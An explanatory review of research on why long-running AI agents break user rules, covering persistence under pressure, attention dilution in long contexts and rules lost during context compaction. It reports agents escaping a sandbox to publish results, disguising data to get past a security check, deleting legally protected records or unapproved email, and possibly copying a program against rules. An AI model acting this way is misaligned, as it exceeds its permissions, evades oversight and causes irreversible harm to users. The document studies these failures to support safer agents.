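OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved when the company's staff used it. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction in their environment, but the new model often kept trying.

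In one test, the model had to improve a method for training a small language model and report its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The task used a public benchmark whose instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but the disclosure couldn't be undone because other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

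This irreversible action is weak evidence for an effect of context growth, even though it came at the end of a long run. The model had nothing to post until it finished the work, and its instructions conflicted. But OpenAI separately found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, so forgetting may have contributed.

Another case looks much less like forgetting. The model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security check blocked it. It then disguised what it was sending and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the check. OpenAI paused access to the model after such incidents, and restored limited access after training it further and adding a monitor that reviews whole runs and can pause them.

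Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested persistence on its own. They gave agents three tasks that could be completed only by breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a collection of records to a set size, which meant deleting records the organisation was legally required to keep. The agent could always stop and report the problem. They then added an instruction to see the task through and, whenever the agent tried to stop early, told it to keep going, up to six times. Across four models, the share of runs with a violation rose from 29.2% to 58.3%.

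The extra messages also prolonged the runs, so part of the increase may come from having more chances to break the rule. Forgetting is a less likely explanation. When a simulated user kept asking the agent whether it was confident in what it had just done and why, violations in the three open-weight models fell to 41.7%, close to the 38.9% without the added pressure. The questions never mentioned the rule, so even if they led the agent to look at it again, the agent must already have had access to it.

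Persistence is different from carelessness because an agent can have either without the other. Suppose a mail server rejects a request to delete 200 messages. A persistent but careful agent might try again later, look for other ways to save space and ask the user before removing anything. An agent with no persistence might have permanently deleted the wrong folder at its third step and then declared the job finished.

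They can also occur together, as when an agent's action is refused and it permanently deletes the messages another way without asking. Long tasks make this more likely even if the agent's memory is perfect, because they contain more obstacles. Agents that give up easily also produce few long runs, so comparing long runs with short ones may partly mean comparing persistent agents with less persistent ones.

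One of OpenAI's milder examples is closer to plain carelessness. When some processes got stuck, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it could do so. No rule or security check was blocking the model. It chose a fix far broader than the problem, and a reminder to check what else was running might have helped.

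## Do agents obey a rule less as the transcript grows, if the rule is still there?

The sentence "do not delete anything until I confirm" stays in the mailbox agent's context word for word until the first compaction. By then, the context might have grown from 15,000 tokens to 180,000, almost all of it other people's mail. Dilution is when this extra material makes the agent more likely to break the rule. Experiments have found dilution, but its size varies widely between models and between rules, and some tests have found none.

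### Why more text might weaken a rule

Most current language models are transformers. When a transformer processes a token, it draws on information from earlier tokens, and a mechanism called attention determines how much it takes from each. The model gives every earlier token a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of a token with score s is:

e^s / (the sum of e^s over all the tokens)

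Every new token adds something to the sum, so the weight on a rule falls unless its score rises.

Suppose the whole rule counts as one token with a score of 10, and every other token scores 0. The rule then gets about 59% of the attention weight in a context of 15,000 tokens, but only 11% at 180,000. Its score would have to rise by about 2.5 to keep its original share. Real models compute many sets of weights in parallel, and the scores depend on the content, so a model could learn to keep finding an important rule in a long context.

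*LongGuard* (2026) measured this decline in six models that screen text for unsafe content. As harmless text around an unsafe passage grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention on the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The text grew 128-fold, so the models compensated for much of the added length. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the space instead, the passage received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so the decline came from competing material rather than length itself.

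A model's design may also matter. According to *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), as the context grows, attention spreads out much more under full attention, where each token can draw on all earlier tokens, than in some sparse designs, where each token draws on only some of them. Under full attention, adjusting the attention scores for length roughly halved the spread and largely restored the model's ability to find information at 32,000 tokens.

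Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave small models two different prompts followed by identical text and measured how much the models' internal states still differed. Past the first few layers of trained models, each doubling of the text removed roughly a third of the difference. In models early in their training, giving the prompt extra attention stopped the decay, which is good evidence that dilution caused it there. But the largest model had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts were about 2,000 tokens at most. Xiang also warns that attention weights are misleading on their own, because models often put heavy weight on tokens that carry little information.

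Thinner attention may make agents break rules, but this evidence doesn't show that it does. Another possible explanation is that agents imitate earlier patterns in the transcript. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents drifted from an assigned goal over more than 100,000 tokens. They linked the drift to a tendency to repeat patterns, which grew as the context got longer. If that is right, a mailbox agent that has archived 500 messages without asking might also delete the next batch without asking, no matter how much attention it still gives the rule.

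Before researchers tested whether models follow rules in long contexts, they mostly tested whether models could find facts in them. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, summarises the two best-known results. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models retrieved facts best from the beginning and end of a context, an effect known as "lost in the middle". In 2025, Hong and colleagues tested 18 models on up to 500,000 tokens and found that none retrieved facts reliably across its whole advertised window. They also popularised the term "context rot".

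### Eight rules in a debugging session

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports the most detailed test of dilution, with 12 models and 4,416 trials. The agent helped an engineering team investigate a fault in a web application. At the second turn, it read a policy document containing eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 turns, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against every rule.

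Each model went through two versions of the session, or arms. In one, it had only the three tools it needed. In the other, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Two models also went through a third arm, with tool descriptions of similar length unrelated to cloud operations.

The clearest decline came from Mistral Large 3. This is how often it obeyed each rule without the extra tools:

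| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
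| No headers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| No "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Gamage concludes that models obey prohibitions less as the transcript grows but keep obeying requirements. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because compliance fell steeply for only two of the five prohibitions, and both ban things that models often use in technical reports. A model that seldom writes "however" can comply with a ban on the word even if the ban no longer affects its output. If Gamage's broader conclusion is right, it could be dangerous, because many security rules are prohibitions, and an operator who sees the required incident number in every response may assume that the agent is still following the whole policy.

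Other models fit this division even less well. Qwen 3.5's obedience to the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but it also left out the required audit marker more than half the time at every depth. Nemotron's obedience to the same bullet-point rule fell from 77% to 43% and then partly recovered. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in 178 trials without the extra tools and two in 185 trials with them. Gamage couldn't establish why. Without the extra tools, the share of reports that broke at least one rule was higher at turn 25 than at turn 5 in seven of the 12 models, lower in three and the same in two.

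Gamage favours the attention explanation but acknowledges that imitation could account for some of the results. Each response that includes the incident number gives the model another example to copy, whereas a response that avoids bullet points leaves no visible example. A response that does contain bullet points stays in the context as a bad example. The experiment can't separate the effects of attention and imitation, and researchers can't see the attention weights of most of the commercial models.

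### Tokens or turns?

In an analysis of 4,004 trials, Gamage found that the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, and that the number of turns added nothing to the prediction. This suggests that an agent that reads long documents would fail after fewer turns than one that exchanges short messages.

Gamage's other results don't fit this well. In the third arm, the neutral tool descriptions reproduced 38% of the effect of the cloud tools in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so most of the effect depended on what the added text was about. Neither model was among the models that showed the asymmetry between prohibitions and requirements. For Mistral, the 10,000 tokens of extra tools lowered obedience to the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but from turn 10 onwards Mistral obeyed the rule at least as often with them as without them. The effect of token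 count may partly reflect other factors, such as response length. Gamage did not adjust for response length, and a longer response contains more chances to use a bullet point.

To turn these results into advice, Gamage defines a "safe turn depth", the turn at which obedience to a rule falls to 50% in the arm with the extra tools. In that arm, Mistral obeyed the bullet-point rule in 53% of trials at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13. Drawing a straight line between those points gives a safe depth of 10.6 turns, with a confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7. Gamage gives 7.1 turns for Qwen 3.5, but this figure matches the arm without the extra tools. With them, Qwen obeyed the rule only 10% of the time at turn 5, so it had no safe depth within the range tested.

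A limit for each model and rule is useful, but 50% compliance is far too low a threshold for irreversible actions. A mailbox agent at that limit would delete without asking in half the cases where it should ask. A 99% threshold would be more sensible, and by that standard Mistral had no safe depth for the bullet-point rule either, since it was already breaking the rule in 27% of trials at turn 5. Gamage suggests repeating the rules before an agent reaches its limit, which a later section assesses.

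### Other tests of long conversations

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in conversations of four to ten turns, with up to three checkable formatting rules per conversation. The models obeyed rules from the opening message as often as rules the user had only just given, and longer conversations made no detectable difference. Adding rules did lower the success rate. With one rule, the models succeeded 33.4% of the time on average, but with three they obeyed all of them only 12.5% of the time. The success rate for each individual rule hardly changed, so the drop came from having more rules to break.

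This matters for long runs because users tend to add rules as they go. If someone gives the mailbox agent a new instruction every half hour, the agent may become more likely to break at least one of them, even if it forgets none.

Ten turns may be too few to reveal a decline. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) ran 50-turn conversations with style and format rules taken from real users' requests. With a single rule given at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. A small part of the decline could be constraint loss, because the researchers dropped old turns when a conversation exceeded a model's context length.

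When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its original level even late in the conversation, so a long context didn't stop the models from obeying a new rule. But accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn. A long context may therefore have made the models lapse sooner, even when the rule was recent.

The two studies also built their conversations differently. Xu and colleagues gave every model the same earlier responses, which a strong model had written in advance, and graded only the final answer. In the 50-turn conversations, the models saw their own earlier responses, including any that broke the rule. Models imitating their own earlier violations could therefore explain part of the difference.

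Several experiments suggest that a transcript's content matters more than its length. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models mostly kept to their goal in a simulated stock-trading task, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over a transcript in which a weaker agent had drifted, they often continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that pressure to act on a competing value, such as security, clearly made coding agents break their instructions more often, while the number of steps had a much less consistent effect.

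In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of content and length more directly. They copied real coding sessions at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, then asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. After the real sessions, many models answered less like a neutral assistant and more as if they had personal tastes. This change was often present at the earliest point tested and didn't grow steadily afterwards. They mainly measured the models' manner, not whether the models kept safety rules. But their results show that the work in a transcript can change a model's behaviour in ways that filler doesn't, so experiments that pad the context with filler may miss part of the effect.

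### At 100,000 tokens and beyond

Gamage's contexts peaked at about 35,000 tokens, far below the limits of current models. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, December 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a collection that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests such as spreading disinformation. It used only the easiest version of each task, which comes with a hint and detailed instructions.

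Longer padding made GPT-4.1-nano refuse harmful requests more often and Grok 4 Fast refuse them less often. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of random text. It isn't clear how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. Hadeliya and colleagues report a fall from about 80% to about 10% in their abstract, but they write in their results section that the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

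Even if the Grok figures were clear, refusal would be a poor measure of how careful an agent is. An agent tidying a mailbox has nothing to refuse; it should do the work and stop to ask at the right moment. An agent could refuse every request to commit fraud and still empty the wrong folder. A confused agent might also refuse more often without being more careful, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals they saw.

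A falling refusal rate is also hard to interpret when the model is failing harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast scored zero on those tasks at 200,000 tokens, so it may have stopped refusing because it could no longer identify the request.

Refusal also comes from training, whereas the user's instruction to wait for confirmation is only in the context. Dilution could therefore weaken that instruction as the transcript grows, without affecting refusals.

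More recent models have done well at finding facts in contexts of this size. Eliav tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on an invented encyclopedia, using up to 512,000 tokens for the two with the largest context windows. Recall stayed nearly perfect until somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. How far it fell depended on the model and the text's formatting. Near their limits, models declined to answer 79% to 90% of the time. But in 5,760 questions about facts that weren't in the text, no model made up an answer.

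This is encouraging for the mailbox agent, since a model that says it can't find an instruction is much safer than one that invents a permission. However, Eliav's questions specified what to look for. When the agent is about to delete a batch of messages, it has to recall the user's rule about deleting unprompted, and a model that is good at answering questions about its context could still fail to do this.

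OpenAI's finding that its model remembered instructions less well in long runs, mentioned in the previous section, is closer to a failure of rule-keeping. When OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions better, the model stayed aligned for longer. This is the best evidence that the problem affects leading models in real work and isn't a fixed property of transformers. But OpenAI gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the decline the training removed. It also doesn't say whether the instructions were still in the context. A model that works for days probably goes through many compactions, so some of the forgetting may have been constraint loss.

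None of these studies measures how well a current model follows a standing safety rule at several hundred thousand tokens. Eliav's test reaches that length but measures recall, and the tests of rules use much shorter contexts. Some compaction experiments include runs that keep the full context, and a later section uses these as another check on whether agents obey a rule less as the context grows.

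### From bullet points to deletions

Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as a security rule, since both are instructions in the context that prohibit something the model would otherwise do. But Gamage admits that nobody had tested whether compliance with the two kinds of rule decays at the same rate.

There are good reasons to expect agents to obey "ask before deleting" for longer than a rule about bullet points. The bullet-point rule applies to every line the agent writes, and an ordinary line contains no reminder of it. The deletion rule applies only when the agent is about to delete something, and the word "delete" in the agent's plan is closely related to the rule's wording. This could give the rule a high attention score when it matters. Agents also often reason before they act, and Xu and colleagues found that turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's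 success rate from 22.3% to 37.6%. Finally, developers train models to avoid destructive actions, whereas Gamage deliberately chose rules that safety training doesn't cover.

But the rule about deleting also has weaknesses. It gets in the way of finishing the job, unlike a rule about punctuation, and the transcript does little to reinforce it. If rules survive because the agent's own responses keep providing examples of following them, an agent that spends two hours archiving newsletters has no examples of asking before it deletes.

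The closest test of such a rule comes from Shen and colleagues, whose proof about accumulating risk appeared in the previous section. They wrote 103 scenarios involving email, files, payments and similar work. In each, the user gave the agent a task with a safety rule, such as getting approval before deleting any email. After an unrelated conversation, the user asked the agent to resume the task. The conversation was either short or long, and the user either repeated the rule at the end or didn't. The rule was always somewhere in the history. The table gives the share of runs in which five of the models finished the task but broke the rule:

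| Model | Short, rule repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, rule repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

The task and the rule were the same in all four versions, so neither harder tasks nor more things to delete can explain the difference. A long history did little harm when the user repeated the rule, so the models could still do the task safely. Violations such as unapproved deletions became much more common only when the rule was far back in a long conversation. In that case, GPT-5.5 broke the rule about 12 times as often as it did after a short conversation.

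It may differ from the kind of dilution that threatens the mailbox agent, though. The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns, which is less than the mailbox agent reads in its first few messages. At that length, the models should have been able to find the rule easily. They may instead have treated the user's request to resume as a new task to which the old rule no longer applied. An agent that works without interruption gets no such request, so it might do better. But it could accumulate 30 times as much text before its first compaction, and the experiment didn't test the effect of that much text.

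An agent can also break a rule it has noticed. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), 12 open models worked on office tasks they could finish only by overriding someone else's authority, such as a manager's approval. The harness pressed them to keep going, much as in the persistence experiment by Lee and colleagues. Almost all the violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool result, and in most of the runs examined for this, the agent had written the rule down before it acted. The agents also broke rules they found in company documents more often than the same rules when the user stated them.

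Investigators can use this to distinguish the causes of a real accident. If the mailbox agent notes at step 58 that it needs confirmation and deletes the messages at step 60 anyway, dilution is an unlikely explanation, however long the context. If the agent hasn't mentioned the rule for 50 steps and its reasoning before the deletion doesn't mention permission, dilution is much more plausible. To test it, investigators could restore the context from just before the deletion and run that step many times, both with the full context and with most of the old mail removed.

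## What does compaction remove from the context?

Compaction can remove a rule from the context altogether, whereas dilution can only weaken it. Researchers have measured retention rates from 0% to 98%. Much of the variation comes from the model that writes the summary, its prompt and the kind of rule.

### Why prohibitions disappear

A summary of the mailbox run might read, "Archived 2,300 newsletters. Continue from message 2,301, then clear out expired promotions." It omits the user's instruction to wait for confirmation, but an agent could still resume work from it, and none of the next steps would fail because of the omission.

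*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a progress summary can keep the task coherent while omitting the limits on what the agent may do. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and so can leave out the rules, which it needs "only to continue correctly".

The agent can also recover other missing information more easily than a user's rule about deleting. If the summary doesn't say which newsletters the agent has archived, it can look in the archive folder, and a coding agent can reread the files it wrote. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary during compaction, then reloads most of its startup content and rereads up to five files. It can therefore recover a rule missing from the summary if the rule is in a startup file, but not if the user only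 typed it into the chat.

Lack of space doesn't explain the loss of a single short rule. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a limit that applies to any compressed memory. Suppose a later question has N possible answers, that answering it takes H bits of information from the history, and that the summary holds only B bits, fewer than H. The chance of a wrong answer is then at least:

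(H − B − 1) / log₂ N

Whether the agent may delete without asking is a yes-or-no question, so H is at most 1 and the formula always allows zero error. Even a very short summary could hold the answer. But the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear which questions will matter. If the agent has spent the last hour archiving newsletters, little in its recent work suggests that a rule about deleting will matter soon.

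Models also find some rules hard to recognise. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) asked models to identify 50 safety rules written in four grammatical forms. GPT-5.4-mini recognised every rule phrased as a command, but only 62% of those phrased as statements of fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". About half the safety sentences they collected from US drug labels take this form. The mailbox's owner might write, "My accountant is still working on last year's return," and expect the agent to leave the tax emails alone. A model summarising the context could easily treat that as background information.

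### Rules planted in long histories

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a test suite called CONPACT to measure whether a user's standing constraints survive compaction. They wrote 15 constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and added them one at a time to the first user message of a long history. The histories came from ordinary chats, tool-using sessions and research runs, and most were about 100,000 tokens long. Each chat history combined about 128 separate conversations, and each tool-using history combined about seven tasks. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the new context still stated the constraint. Its verdict matched a human's in all 50 cases compared.

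These are the retention rates for summaries written by four models with two prompts:

| Model and summary prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
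| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Wang and colleagues report that 17% of constraints were retained on average across all methods and models, but the results varied widely. Two of the methods don't write summaries, one of which keeps only the last five turns, and they retained almost nothing. Without those two methods, the three open models retained about 9% on average. GPT-5.4-mini retained about 50%, even though it received longer histories, of 220,000 tokens.

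The prompt made a large difference. The default Anthropic prompt doesn't mention rules, while the Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, requires a section on constraints and preferences. The Pi prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's retention from 26% to 98% in the research runs, but lowered it from 28.3% to 6.7% in the chats. Perhaps a rule from the first of 128 conversations looked out of date by the end, even though the user had said it applied for the rest of the session.

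When Wang and colleagues changed the Anthropic prompt to explicitly request that every lasting constraint be preserved, retention in the chats rose substantially, to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 37.6% for Qwen3, but most of the rules still disappeared. A small model that read the user's messages one at a time found over 90% of the rules, as a later section explains, so they weren't especially hard to recognise. It is probably harder to pick one out of 100,000 tokens while also summarising everything else.

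### Length, position and wording

Retention reached about 90% in tool-using histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as Wang and colleagues lengthened them to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, at a few hundred tokens, so summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the original.

Context growth itself can make an agent lose rules. A larger context window lets the agent work longer before compaction, but each summary then has to compress more and is more likely to omit a rule. Compacting earlier would lower that risk for each summary, but the agent would compact more often, and each compaction could lose the rule. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results can't show whether compacting earlier or later keeps more rules over a whole run.

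Compaction also removed early rules more often than late ones. In the tool-using histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt retained 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. When Wang and colleagues halved the histories to 50,000 tokens, these figures rose to 59%, 70% and 81%. They think the distance between the rule and the request for a summary explains this, since halving the history shortens that distance most for the earliest rules. Users tend to set rules at the start of a job, where retention was lowest in this test.

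Emphasizing a rule made it more likely to survive compaction, but only up to a point. With the same model and prompt, a plainly worded rule survived 24.4% of the time. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised that to 38.3%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36.3%. Using both phrases gave 37.1%, no better than using one. In the chats, stating the rule at ten different points also made it much more likely to survive than stating it once, but the benefit levelled off at about 30.

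Retention also varied by type of rule. Averaged across the three sources, rules about how to work, such as searching the web before answering, survived least often. Preferences between equally good answers, such as metric or imperial units, tended to survive most often, but with gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt they survived only 36% of the time.

An isolated sentence in somebody else's conversation may be easier to lose than a real instruction, so Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in software bug reports. They used the records of coding agents that had worked on those reports. No method retained more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5%, even though the bug report came much earlier, because some agents had repeated the constraint as they worked. A rule is therefore more likely to survive if the agent keeps mentioning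 it, but the mailbox agent has little reason to mention a rule about deleting while it is archiving newsletters.

### Losses over repeated compactions

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on long jobs. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The task prompt gives three rules once, at the start: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The researchers checked every summary for all three:

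| Model | Average number of rules missing | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

With the same harness and summary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. The prompt asked for lasting constraints, but that wasn't enough on its own to preserve them. These figures may slightly overstate retention because another model checked which rules were present. When a researcher relabelled 110 summaries by hand, most disagreements were over rules that the model had wrongly marked as present.

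Losses can be expected to accumulate from one summary to the next. Across the three models, the first summary was missing an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

But these averages probably exaggerate the effect. The GPT models compacted far more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so the later figures come mostly from models that dropped more rules throughout. This can't explain the whole increase, though. GPT-5.4 dropped more than one rule on average at its first compaction, so if each model contributed about a third of the first summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex can't have averaged more than about 1.8 at its first. Its overall average was 2.73, so its later summaries must have dropped more rules.

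Salle and colleagues also suggest that cheating could cause some of the omissions. A model that is already copying the original program may be less likely to write down the rule against copying.

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) followed the same 20 project rules through three compactions, which avoided the problem of a changing mix of runs. The rules came up naturally in an 88-turn conversation, and each departed from common practice. For example, the client had vetoed a popular database, and the retry limit was seven instead of the usual three. The summaries fully preserved 91% of the rules after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. Compression also increased from 9-fold to 31-fold, so part of the decline may come from harsher compression rather than repeated compaction.

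The choice of unusual rules matters because an agent that has lost one can easily fall back on common practice without noticing a gap. Missing facts are easier to notice. When Zahn and Chana asked a model about measurements that a summary had dropped, it said it didn't have them and never made one up, but in ordinary work nobody asks the agent whether it has forgotten a rule.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar decline in the standing instructions that programmers had written for 20 coding agents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly halve the instructions' length and told it to keep every safety rule and procedural command word for word. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, compared with 83% of the procedural commands. After five rounds, only 10% of the safety rules remained.

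If each round had kept 53% of the rules that reached it, only about 4% would have survived all five. A rule that survives once therefore seems somewhat more likely to survive again. But these were instruction files, not transcripts, and no new work was added between rounds. The researchers also cut off any output that ran over the length limit, so some rules may have been lost only because they came at the end.

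### Instructions from real users

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions from a dataset called SWE-chat. They identified 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction and that still applied, then checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints. A second model that judged the same summaries found that they had dropped 24.5%.

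The summaries dropped only 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. "Do not delete anything until I confirm" could belong to either of these last two groups. The samples are small, with only 39 instructions about how to work, so the true loss rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 52%. In the second judge's results, the loss rate was higher for instructions about how to work than for exclusions, but both were still dropped much more often than feature requirements.

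Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, which let a summary pass if it clearly implied a constraint without stating it. If an agent has already built a button that the user asked for, a description of the finished work implies that requirement, but it seldom implies that the agent had to ask permission first.

### Reconciling 17% with 81%

The two studies tested different models, which could explain why retention averaged 17% in CONPACT but was 81% in SWE-chat. On ProgramBench, changing only the model moved retention from 9% to 83%, a range that includes both results. CONPACT's average comes largely from small open models and methods that don't write summaries. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.6 retained far more of the ProgramBench rules than the other two models tested.

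CONPACT's main test also planted its constraint as a single sentence in an unrelated history. In a real session, the user's instructions usually relate to the work, and the user or the agent may repeat them, which probably helps them survive compaction. But the bug-report constraints were also real, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. CONPACT didn't test GPT-5.4-mini on those constraints, so the low figure may be due more to the weaker models than to the constraints themselves.

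The degree of compression may also contribute to the difference in retention. Zahn and Chana found that 91% of rules survived 9-fold compression, while CONPACT compressed 100,000-token histories about 182-fold. CONPACT counted a rule as retained only if the summary stated it, whereas SWE-chat also counted rules that were clearly implied. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, and excluding them lowers its retention from 81% to about 74%.

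The SWE-chat results for instructions about how to work are the closest guide to how well a strong coding agent retains a rule about asking first. They suggest that a single compaction removes roughly one such rule in three. The rate for a mailbox agent could be quite different, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests. Salle and colleagues think newer models may write better summaries, but they can't separate this from other differences in training.

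### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

Developers could easily miss this problem because an agent can lose its rules and still score well. Salle and colleagues ran their agents on ProgramBench and two other long benchmarks, which involve replicating machine-learning papers and training small language models. Lowering the compaction threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000 made the agents compact far more often, but the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meaningfully change. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-replication tasks did fall, from about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above to 0.38 at 160,000.

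These benchmarks are an easy test of compaction because the goal never changes, no user adds instructions partway through, and the agent's work stays on disk. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the whole earlier context to a file that the agent could read later. This didn't clearly improve scores on any of the benchmarks, which suggests that the agents usually had enough information without it. Compaction does much more damage when the task depends on details scattered through the context. Salle and colleagues cite a GPT-5 agent with compaction that scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input.

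An agent working in a mailbox can check its progress after compaction because the messages are still there, but the user's instructions may exist only in the chat. An agent whose summary had lost the rule about deleting could still get full marks on a test that counted correctly archived newsletters.

ProgramBench scores an agent by the share of tests that its rebuilt program passes. A copy of the original would presumably pass them all, so an agent that loses the rule against copying could score higher by breaking it.

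Testing only one compaction also misses part of the problem. Colaco and Lahjouji had a very small model read a long document and compact its notes at intervals, then asked it for 12 facts from the text. With repeated summaries, it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts, and it did worst when it compacted most often. When it could search an archive of the full text, it recalled about 95%. They report that a standard test with a single question can't distinguish the two methods. According to *Governance Decay* (2026), researchers who worked on compaction earlier aimed for accuracy or speed and never measured whether safety rules survived.

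Ordinary scores don't reflect rule violations, so Salle and colleagues rescored their runs on ProgramBench and the model-training benchmark, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however many compactions a run had. The new scores fell from 0.03 below that average in runs without compaction to 0.14 below with four to seven compactions and 0.28 below with 32 or more. These figures don't show that compaction caused the violations, because runs with more compactions were also longer, and each group of runs contained at most three violations per model.

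## Does losing a rule lead to the forbidden action?

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then does what the rule would have prevented. The occasion may never arise, or the agent may be cautious enough to ask before acting. Several experiments have removed rules from agents' contexts, and most found many more forbidden actions. The size of the increase depends on the kind of rule, the wording of the summary and how directly the next step calls for the forbidden action.

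### The mailbox experiment

Wang and colleagues re-created Summer Yue's accident with the open model gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summary prompt. They filled a mailbox with 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens, and asked the agent to go through it and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The deletion tool did not require approval. A scripted user told the agent to keep going but never authorised a deletion. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it once, and the agent continued from the summary.

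The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. Another 100 sessions started from the same summaries, but the script repeated the rule in its first message. The agent deleted email in 13 of those sessions.

In the sessions without the reminder, the summary kept the rule in 25 and lost it in 75. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%).

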